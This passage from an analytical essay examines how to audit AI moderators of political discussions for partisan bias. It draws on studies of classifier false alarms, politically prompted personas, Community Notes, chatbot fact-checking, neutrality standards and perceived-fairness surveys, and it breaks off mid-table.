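The word "you" can have this effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested Anthropic's Haiku on comments that human raters had found free of what each forum's dataset was meant to capture, such as hate speech. When asked the forum's own question, Haiku flagged comments containing "you" between 2.9 and 7.8 percentage points more often than those without it. The gap was 11 to 28 points when Haiku was asked whether comments were toxic. If supporters of the identification requirement argue with their opponents directly while the opponents mostly criticise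 the legislature, the supporters could get more undeserved warnings. The problem may be smaller in real conversations, though. "You" did not raise the false alarm rate in a set of dialogues where most harmless turns addressed the other person.

An asymmetry found in one system may not exist in another. Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million generated sentences through seven moderation systems, according to *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication. The systems often disagreed, particularly about groups defined by education, interests or class, and Mistral's was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech.

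Occasionally a raw comparison is enough. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that ChatGPT warned users about links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed but not about similar links to the Democratic platform ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. Unless WinRed's links really were riskier, different base rates can't explain the gap. If OpenAI's account is right, the incident also shows that a partisan asymmetry can arise without any political preference in the model.

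### Moderators with a political persona

An operator's instructions might give a moderator a character with political leanings. To test how this affects hate-speech detection, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* had six openly available models take the Political Compass Test in the roles of 200,000 invented people. For each model, the researchers picked 400 of these people with extreme results and had the model classify the same material in each role.

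Llama-3.1-70B classified about 78 percent of 10,000 statements correctly with or without a political role. But it flagged 36.7 percent of the statements as hate speech when playing people on the libertarian left, and 31.5 percent when playing people on the authoritarian right. In the left-wing roles it caught more of the real hate speech (83.5 against 73.8 percent) but also wrongly flagged more statements, and the two effects largely cancelled out in its overall accuracy.

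A moderator can be stricter without being partisan, so the researchers also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of these as hateful, so the share a model flagged is its catch rate. In left-wing roles, Llama-3.1-70B caught 64.9 percent of attacks on Democrats and 55.5 percent of attacks on Republicans. In right-wing roles, it caught 49 percent of attacks on Democrats and 68 percent of attacks on Republicans. Qwen2.5-32B also caught a larger share of the attacks on its assigned role's side. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was stricter in left-wing roles, whichever group the posts attacked.

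*SubData* (2024) found the same general strictness in three models. In left-wing roles, they detected more hate speech against every group, including Christians, men and white people. But the choice of model mattered more than the role. Averaged over both kinds of role, Llama detected 49 percent of the hate speech, Mistral 36 percent and Qwen 20 percent.

*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found almost no effect. The model IDEFICS-3 classified memes while playing 60 politically extreme roles. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.863 between roles from the same political quadrant and 0.851 between roles from different ones. Labelling the roles as left-wing or right-wing made little difference on this set of memes, but on a second set agreement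 was 0.807 between the two camps and about 0.85 within each.

The two results are compatible. The later study included IDEFICS-3 and again found only a small difference on memes, 0.863 within quadrants and 0.843 between them. The large differences came from bigger models judging attacks on political groups, where Llama-3.1-70B's agreement fell from 0.583 within quadrants to 0.414 between them. The effect of a persona seems to depend on both the model and the material. These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers chose extreme roles to make any effect easier to see, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to how a milder persona would affect a current moderator.

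### Whose judgement the labels reflect

All these error rates depend on reference labels, and people disagree about what deserves removal. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed half a million ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five people rated each comment, and they agreed only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). The dataset deliberately included many disputed comments, so agreement on ordinary messages may be higher.

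Liberals had about 25 percent lower odds than conservatives of wanting the same comment removed, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, race and education. Conservatives also rated the comments as more toxic, by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Liberals and conservatives who found a comment equally toxic were about equally likely to want it removed. In this sample, then, liberals and conservatives differed more in what they found toxic than in how much toxicity they would tolerate. The respondents came from Amazon's crowdwork site and don't represent the American public.

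Chen and Lee then simulated how the make-up of a group of moderators affects whom it protects. Moderation removed 22.5 percent of the toxicity that women perceived when 10 percent of the moderators were men, and 12 percent when 90 percent were men. Small groups sometimes got less protection than others even when their share of the moderators matched their share of the population. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users, for example, got less protection than other users until they made up more than about 40 percent of the moderators. The simulations did not vary the moderators' politics, so the size of the equivalent partisan effect is unknown.

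An audit can miss a moderator's bias if the labels it uses are biased too. Suppose that in the worked example each side actually committed 40 violations, but the readers, who mostly lean left, also marked 40 blunt but civil messages from the right as violations. The developers had trained the moderator on labels from similar people, so it flags 75 percent of those messages too. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the audit still finds equal error rates. Judged by the correct labels, however, the moderator caught 30 violations on the right and raised 53 false alarms. Its false alarm rate is 5.5 percent on the right and 2.5 percent on the left, so Bill's complaint is justified.

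An auditor can check whether the labelers' politics affect the measured error rates by recruiting readers from both sides to label the comments, without showing them who wrote each comment or what the moderator did. The auditor then calculates the error rates separately with each side's labels. If the right's false alarm rate is higher than the left's even by the left's labels, the moderator is probably biased. If it is higher only by the right's labels, the sides disagree about what counts as uncivil, and more data from the same log won't resolve that disagreement. Factual corrections raise a similar problem when the sides disagree about what is true.

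## What counts as neutral when the sides differ on the facts

Suppose the moderator of the voter-identification discussion also corrects false statements of fact, and that supporters of the requirement make 30 false claims while opponents make 10. These numbers are invented, and opponents might make more false claims in another discussion. A moderator that corrects every false claim will correct supporters three times as often. One that corrects both sides equally often will have to ignore some false claims or dispute some true ones. People could defend either policy as neutral.

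### Five standards of neutrality

The rival standards are equal numbers of corrections, the same rule for every claim, equal error rates, approval by both sides, and abstaining from factual judgements. To compare them, suppose the moderator's rule is to correct any claim that official figures contradict and, for simplicity, that it never corrects a true claim. The supporters' 30 errors are mostly about how many people voted illegally, and official figures contradict 27 of them. The opponents' 10 errors are mostly about what happened at particular polling stations, and official figures contradict only 5 of them.

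| Standard | Corrections to supporters | Corrections to opponents | False claims left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Same rule for every claim | 27 | 5 | 8 |
| Equal error rates (90% caught) | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| No factual judgements | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Approval by both sides has no row because the result depends on which corrections the participants would accept.

Anyone can check that a moderator has corrected both sides equally often, without trusting its judgement of the facts. A quota also limits the damage a biased moderator can do. But here it leaves 20 of the supporters' false claims uncorrected, and people who see the moderator correct some claims may assume that the rest are true. This false balance makes the two sides look equally accurate when they are not. A side that knows about the quota can also make false claims freely once it has used up its ten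 corrections.

Applying the same rule to every claim is closer to how a referee works. Participants can read the rule in advance, and the moderator doesn't need to know who is on which side. But a neutrally worded rule can still cover one side's errors better than the other's. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* gives the example of social media platforms' rules on COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation, which did not explicitly target political content. This misinformation was more common in vaccine-sceptical communities, so enforcement affected them most. These communities had increasingly come to defend vaccine refusal as a civil right, a message aligned with conservatism.

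Equal error rates would fix the uneven coverage. The operator could give the moderator better sources on polling stations, so that it catches 90 percent of false claims on both sides. Without such sources, the moderator would have to accept weaker evidence against opponents than against supporters, so it would no longer apply the same rule to both. Measuring error rates also requires reference labels for which claims are true, and the sides may disagree about those labels.

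A moderator could instead make only the corrections that people on both sides accept. One version, maximum equal approval, picks the best-liked response among those that both sides approve of equally. People then don't have to trust the operator to decide what is true, and they are probably more willing to listen to a correction their own side endorses. But either side can block a true correction by rejecting it, and the moderator may end up saying only things too vague to object to.

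A moderator that abstains from judging facts avoids the risk of making a partisan or mistaken judgment. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that chatbots acting as fact-checkers significantly changed people's trust in news even when they were wrong or inconclusive. If Ann overstates the number of illegal votes, Dan can correct her himself, but he may not know the right figure. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, also point out that inaction implicitly favours the stronger side. A moderator that writes summaries can't fully abstain, because reporting that supporters "pointed to thousands of illegal votes" repeats Ann's claim, while omitting it may leave out the supporters' main reason.

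A moderator could be called neutral if it corrects both sides an equal number of times, applies the same rule to both, or has the same error rates for both. These three standards would lead to much the same corrections if both sides made equally many false claims and those claims were equally easy to check. How much the standards conflict in practice depends on how much the sides differ in these two respects.

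### Unequal sanctions under a uniform rule

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US presidential election in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. Half had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024).

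The researchers then looked at what these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Because fact-checkers might lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Republican-only panels also rated the sites that Trump supporters shared as less trustworthy, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, a news summary of the paper.

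With base rates this far apart, a platform could suspend far more conservatives than liberals without treating them differently. The study does not show that Twitter was neutral, and the researchers say they can't rule out bias. The ratio of suspensions (4.4) is close to the ratio of bad links (about 4), but this could be a coincidence. If Twitter suspended only the heaviest sharers, the ratio of suspensions would depend on how many people on each side were above the cut-off, not on the averages. Twitter may also have suspended some accounts for reasons unrelated to misinformation.

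The ratings are also limited because they apply to whole websites, and an untrustworthy site can publish a true story. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) gets closer to individual claims by using Community Notes, the programme in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so the programme is a working example of approval by both sides.

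X's algorithm explains each rating as a sum of several parts. In simplified form:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

If only left-leaning raters like a note, the algorithm can attribute their ratings to its slant, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when raters with opposite positions approve. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so a good note that few people see may never appear.

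Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred the politics of each post's author mainly from the accounts the author followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

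If only helpful notes are counted, users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The imbalance was greatest on health, where Republicans wrote 81.9 percent of the flagged posts, and smallest on the economy, where they wrote 63.7 percent.

### Who rates the claims and who chooses them

Republican posts attracted more proposed notes in Community Notes, and raters found a larger share of those notes helpful. After adjustment for topic and for the author's verification status, followers and number of posts, the odds that a note would be rated helpful were still 63 percent higher for Republican posts. Democrats might be more active in Community Notes and target their opponents, which could explain the larger number of proposed notes. But if the extra notes were mostly partisan attacks, raters should have found a smaller share of them helpful. The algorithm can filter out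 such attacks well, as it did on Joe Biden's posts, where only 13 of 1,011 proposed notes reached helpful status.

This defence depends on the algorithm actually requiring agreement across party lines. X infers raters' positions from how they rate notes rather than asking which party they support, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) cautions that these positions may also capture disagreements unrelated to party. Some notes might therefore reach helpful status because people who differ on something other than party agree on them. Li and Bakker report that the positions align closely with ideology in practice, so such notes are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2.3 to 1.

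The number of posts doesn't explain the gap either, since Democrats wrote more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the". But people can only flag posts they see, and the sample doesn't account for how many people read each post. If the most widely read political posts came mostly from Republicans, that could explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers identified partisans, as it was 1.7 to 1 with one of their two main methods alone and 2.1 to 1 with the other.

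Choosing which claims to check can introduce bias even if every verdict is correct. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 35,014 statements that the American fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes had rated between 2008 and 2023. Statements rated false were 88.1 percent more likely than those rated true to mention Democratic politicians, and 26.5 percent less likely to mention Republican ones. This measures whom a statement is about, not who made it. False statements that mentioned politicians were more often pro-Republican, so many were probably attacks on Democrats.

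There are at least two explanations. False attacks on Democrats may be more common, or fact-checkers may be more inclined to check them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they leave out the statements that fact-checkers passed over. For the same reason, an audit of a moderator has to include factual claims that the moderator ignored.

It is less clear whether the American results apply elsewhere. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. For example, conservative politicians and other public figures in Britain and Germany linked to lower-quality news sources than liberal ones did. But none of these datasets comes from a moderated discussion, and people who post election hashtags are not typical voters. David Rand, one of the researchers, says the argument would be the same if liberals had shared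 more misinformation and received more suspensions.

### When both sides agree that a claim is false

Agreement on the facts would not settle how a moderator should respond to a false claim. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans one headline that favoured their own party and one that favoured the opposing party. They told respondents that fact-checkers had established that both headlines were false.

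| Response to the false headlines | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

The researchers distinguish three possible reasons for such a gap. The sides may disagree about what is false (a *fact gap*), each may want to keep falsehoods that help its own party (*party promotion*), or they may differ over whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all (a *preference gap*). Respondents who were told that the headlines were false still rated about a fifth of them accurate, so the fact gap did not fully close. But among people who rated a headline inaccurate, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The same was true of eight headlines that both parties considered about equally inaccurate.

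Democrats, but not Republicans, also showed some party promotion. They wanted to remove 75 percent of the false headlines that favoured Republicans and 64 percent of those that favoured Democrats. The preference gap was much larger, but it may not be permanent, because the survey dates from 2021 and people may have been following their party leaders' positions at the time.

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, a survey experiment with 2,564 people, found that views on removing falsehoods differed by party, although the poster's politics made little or no difference. Members of the same party disagree too. According to *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), more than 20 percent of conservatives disagreed with the majority of conservatives about when platforms should label misleading articles or show them to fewer people. These disagreements may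 partly reflect different judgements about how much harm an article would do.

A moderator therefore makes two decisions about a disputed claim, whether it is false and what to do if it is. If the moderator hides Ann's claim about illegal votes, Bill may object even if he knows the figure is wrong. A correction that leaves the claim visible is likely to cause less conflict, but we can't tell how much less from these surveys, which mostly covered stronger measures. An auditor should report the two decisions separately, because a moderator could judge the facts accurately on both sides and still hide one side's errors while only correcting the other's.

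### Language models as fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 requests that users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 to check posts on X. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate.

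This matches the results from human fact-checkers and Community Notes, but it isn't fully independent confirmation. The chatbots may have learned from the same fact-checks or found them while searching the web. Users also chose which posts to ask about, and may have picked the most doubtful ones from one party but a wider range from the other.

When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they gave the same verdict 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. An operator could therefore change which participants get corrected just by switching models. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can build into their own software agreed with the fact-checkers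 more often, at a rate not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. All these systems date from 2025, and newer models may well be more accurate. But with human agreement at 64 percent, even a much better model would often contradict some competent fact-checker.

A model can also avoid a clear verdict. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 24,439 posts on which Grok gave an answer. Grok rated 40 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20 percent mixed, and declined to rate the rest. The researchers had Perplexity check a sample of the claims Grok rated mixed, and it rated 100 of the 167 it could resolve as accurate. Perplexity may have been wrong about some of them, but "mixed" could be a form of false balance if a moderator uses it more often for one side's true claims. The results also show that many of the claims people doubt are true. A moderator that only corrects people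 never tells the group when Dan's disputed figure is right, so an audit should count confirmations as well as corrections.

Errors about election facts matter particularly in the voter-identification discussion. In tests for ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash came a close second, answering 84 percent of questions on US elections accurately, while Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark got between 61 and 66 percent right. Every model did worse in Spanish. If more participants on one side write in Spanish, the moderator could make more errors about that side's claims even if it has no political lean.

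Operators can reduce such errors by preparing the evidence in advance. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled, but did better with curated evidence. For a planned discussion, the organisers could compile a file on identification laws and let people from both sides inspect it beforehand. The moderator could then limit its corrections to claims the file covers, although whoever compiles the file would still choose those claims.

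The identity of the fact-checker can also matter. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers named the chatbot, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, by contrast, reports that a chatbot's perceived political side did not affect how well it lowered trust in false headlines. People may react more strongly to Grok's association with Elon Musk than to a general impression that a chatbot leans one way. The same correction could therefore work less well for one side because of which chatbot is named as its source, and an audit of the text alone would miss this.

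### AI-written corrections that both sides rate

Li and Bakker tested a language model that writes Community Notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system searched for evidence and published 1,614 notes on posts that users had flagged. X labelled the notes as AI-written and put them through the same rating process as human notes. Li and Bakker compared the AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

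X published 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. That comparison is unfair to the AI system because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes receive fewer ratings. The researchers therefore compared individual ratings, scoring them 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The table shows the average ratings estimated by their statistical model.

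| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

All three groups rated the AI notes at least slightly higher than the human notes, which supports Li and Bakker's conclusion that language models can write corrections with broad appeal. But the advantage almost disappears among right-leaning raters. The gap between left and right was 0.028 for human notes and 0.111 for AI notes, about four times as large. The AI notes are therefore better if the goal is to make each side's approval as high as possible, but worse if the goal is for both sides to approve equally.

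The wider gap doesn't prove that the AI notes were biased. Some posts received only an AI note, and if those posts came mostly from conservatives, right-leaning raters may have disliked the corrections for that reason. The ratings also measure helpfulness, not truth. Still, the gap could matter more as AI writes more of the notes. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, AI systems wrote about 11 percent of the helpful notes on X in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January 2026.

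### How current definitions treat facts

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. For a whole system, the developers can make it respond the same way to everyone, adapt it to each user's views, or disclose its general biases. The last approach is to have many systems with different biases, so users can choose.

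Most of these approaches were designed for a chatbot with one user, and some don't work for a group. A moderator can't adapt a public correction to both Ann's views and Dan's, and participants who share a discussion can't each choose their own moderator. Responding the same way to everyone repeats the same-rule standard. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints suits the question of whether the state should require identification, but it can mislead on how many people voted illegally. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that giving opposing perspectives equal weight can lend credibility to weak ones, and that neutrality may require a model to include lower-quality information, even misinformation.

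*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by applying different standards to different kinds of question. It tests AI answers about the news and is based on interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. The test sorts prompts into types such as factual, loaded and normative. A model should correct the false premise of a loaded question without overcorrecting, and should balance its answer to a normative question, which asks what ought to happen. The test separately checks whether the factual claims in each answer are true.

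The experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) than about whether a claim was true (0.39). Many of the factual disagreements were about how strictly to judge a claim, such as whether there was enough evidence to say that "most states" held some view. The experts also had detailed rules for judging neutrality, though the full rules are not public. Their agreement shows that people can apply those rules consistently, but not that both political sides would accept them.

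The researchers tested four models in May 2026. An answer passed the factual accuracy test only if it contained no false claims, a demanding standard when answers averaged 11 to 19 claims.

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claims | Direction of non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each right |
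| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate but ranked third on neutrality, and its failures were the most one-sided. An operator who chose a moderator for accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that frames true statements to favour one side. The accuracy scores are less certain than the neutrality scores, because the LLM judge sometimes marked as false claims that experts had accepted.

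The US government also separates truth from neutrality in its rules for buying language models. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must not take a political party's side or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

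*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. It requires them to write both principles into new contracts for language models, and it drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and the memo gives the example of a test with pairs of political prompts. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) put the principles into its own purchasing rules. The principles would cover a language model that a federal agency bought to moderate a public consultation, but not one that a private platform uses.

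The order doesn't rank the two principles or define neutrality as equal treatment of the parties, so a moderator that corrects one side more often doesn't violate the order for that reason alone. But a vendor that relies on paired prompts could get a misleading result. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that thousands of non-citizens voted in a state, and the other asks for evidence that officials turned away thousands of eligible voters. If only one of these happened, a truthful model will help with one request and correct the other, and a judge that compares helpfulness will mark the pair uneven. To avoid this, an auditor should build pairs from claims that are equally well supported, or grade factual prompts for accuracy instead.

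The order also mixes facts and values when it describes DEI. Its description includes both distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If Eve says that black residents of the state are less likely to have photo identification, official data might confirm or refute her claim. If she calls the difference systemic racism, she is also interpreting it. A cautious vendor might make its moderator avoid the whole subject, and the group would lose a relevant fact.

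### One claim about voter fraud

Separating facts from values works well for some claims and badly for others, and a single message can contain both kinds. Suppose a state review of four million ballots found that non-citizens had cast 30 of them, and Ann writes, "Thousands of non-citizens voted here last year. Fraud is out of control, and photo identification is the only fair way to stop it."

The moderator can check Ann's first sentence against the review. It could reply that the review found 30 such ballots, link to it, and add that the group has to decide whether this justifies an identification requirement. Ann can still argue for the requirement, and nobody has to rely on the wrong number. If Frank writes that no non-citizen ever votes, the moderator should cite the same review to correct him, which would also help show that it is even-handed.

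"Fraud is out of control" is harder to assess. Ann and Dan could both accept the figure of 30 and still disagree, because Ann thinks any illegal vote cancels out a legal one and Dan thinks 30 in four million is negligible. They might also disagree about what counts as fraud, since some of the 30 may have believed they were allowed to vote. If the moderator calls the phrase false, it takes Dan's side on a question of values. Writing "only 30" would also take his side, even though the number is correct.

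The review can also miss cases, so Ann could reply that the 30 illegal votes are only the ones the state caught. The moderator should then explain how the review worked and how likely it was to miss illegal votes, but no method can prove that there were no others. The group still has to decide who bears the burden of proof, which depends partly on whether people worry more about illegal votes or about eligible voters who can't vote.

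Ann's final point combines a factual claim with a judgement about fairness. A driving licence shows who someone is but often doesn't prove citizenship, so a photo requirement might not stop the votes she is worried about. The moderator could point this out without saying whether the requirement is fair. But Ann might reasonably ask whether the moderator examines her opponents' predictions as closely. If Dan writes that the requirement will stop thousands of eligible people from voting, the moderator can't check this against records because it hasn't happened yet. If the moderator corrected only claims that existing records contradict, it would correct Ann's count and let Dan's prediction stand, even if both were equally exaggerated. The moderator could ask Dan what evidence his estimate rests on, so that both claims are at least examined to some extent.

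## Asking both sides whether the moderator was fair

The moderator corrected Ann's wrong figure but only asked Dan what evidence he had for his prediction. Ann may think this unfair even if the moderator was right both times, and the transcript may not show that she does. Researchers therefore also ask participants how fair the moderator was. If opponents of the identification requirement rate its fairness at 5.6 out of 7 on average and supporters rate it at 5.0, the perceived-fairness gap is 0.6. This gap matters in itself because people who think a moderator is against them may ignore it or leave, but it is only weak evidence that the moderator actually favoured a side.

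### Building the survey

Participants should rate at least three statements, not just one about fairness, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): "The moderator treated me fairly", "The moderator treated people who disagree with me fairly" and "The moderator tried to influence the group's conclusion". Anyone who agrees with the last statement should also say which position the moderator seemed to favour.

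The statement about the other side is there because people are bad at noticing bias in their own favour. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Americans rate AI answers to political questions. On average, people found an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that presented both sides. So if the moderator favoured Ann, Bill and Carol, all three might honestly call it fair. If Carol says that it treated her well but was unfair to Dan, her answer is stronger evidence than the same complaint from Dan, because she has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

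The best time to ask is right after the discussion, before the organisers announce the result of any vote, since people who lost may blame the moderator. As with intervention rates, organisers should record each participant's side before the discussion begins. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, recorded party beforehand on a nine-point scale from strongly Democrat to strongly Republican, and excluded anyone who chose the midpoint. A fairness survey should keep undecided people, who have less reason to feel that the moderator is against them. The sign-up form is a safer place to ask about politics, because asking minutes before the chat could put people in a partisan mood.

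To compute the gap, the auditor averages the ratings on each side of a discussion, subtracts one average from the other, and averages these differences over many discussions. A single discussion is weak evidence because one person's rating can change which side seems more satisfied. Suppose the supporters, Ann, Bill and Carol, rate the moderator 6, 3 and 6, while Dan, Eve and Frank on the other side rate it 6, 6 and 5. The averages are 5.0 and 5.67, so the supporters seem less satisfied by 0.67 points. If Bill had given a 6, the supporters would have seemed more satisfied by 0.33 points.

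### The hostile media effect

People strongly committed to a side often see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. The students had stated their sympathies beforehand.

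| | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Mixed or neutral (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the coverage (1 = biased against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = biased for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel they recalled as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share they recalled as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |

Everyone watched the same broadcasts, so the 3.8-point difference between the committed groups can't reflect different treatment. The coverage may still have leaned a little, because the neutral students also placed it on the anti-Israeli side of fair. People could easily react the same way to an AI moderator. Bill and Eve could read the same summary and each conclude that it favours the other.

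Asking students only how fair the coverage was might have missed most of the disagreement between the two groups. On average, pro-Israeli students placed the coverage 2.1 points from fair in one direction, and pro-Arab students placed it 1.7 points from fair in the other. As plain fairness ratings, which ignore direction, those answers differ by only about 0.4. A small gap in perceived fairness can therefore mean that both sides feel about equally wronged, so the survey should include a question about whom the moderator favoured.

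Vallone and colleagues propose two explanations for the effect. Partisans may agree about what a report contains but think a fair one would have favoured their side, because they believe the evidence does. They may also perceive or remember the content differently, as the students' estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest. An auditor can tell these apart by asking participants how many of their side's points the moderator's summary included, then comparing their answers with the actual count. If Ann says one and the summary contains four, she has misremembered it. If she says four and still finds it unfair, she disagrees about what a fair summary would be.

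The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent called the media generally fair. Among those who saw bias, 89 percent thought it was against their own candidate. In pilot studies after the election, supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated specific articles and did not generally see hostile bias, and by then few of them felt strongly about either man. In the Beirut experiment, students who considered themselves well informed saw more bias. An auditor should therefore expect larger disagreements among activists than among people recruited at random, and should be careful about comparing the two groups.

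### Comparing an AI moderator with a human one

Some people distrust a moderator simply because it is an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person read about six tasks in organised political discussions, such as summarising contributions or detecting disruption. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining and rated the discussion's quality, including whether it would be fair and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

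AI lowered interest in taking part by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). These average effects are small, but they were concentrated among people who saw few benefits and many risks in AI. People with the opposite attitudes showed little or no aversion to AI-led discussion. Respondents were particularly wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, but rated AI fact-checking much like human fact-checking.

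Everyone in that experiment judged a description, and some might feel differently after experiencing AI moderation. But people also rely on descriptions when deciding whether to join a discussion. If one side distrusts AI more, fewer of its members may sign up, and those who do will be less distrustful than the rest. A fairness survey at the end would then understate the gap between the sides. Organisers can check for this by comparing how many people on each side drop out after learning that an AI will moderate.

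Distrust of AI doesn't always show up in ratings. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) studied how users report posts and found that ratings of the process did not differ significantly whether the moderator was a human, a bot or unspecified. The average rating for consistency, for example, was 5.55 with a bot and 5.54 otherwise. Such overall averages could still hide opposite reactions from two political sides.

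An auditor can distinguish objections to the AI from general suspicion of moderators by randomly assigning some discussions to a human moderator with the same instructions. In the invented results below, the left opposes the identification requirement and the right supports it.

| Moderator | Left's rating | Right's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
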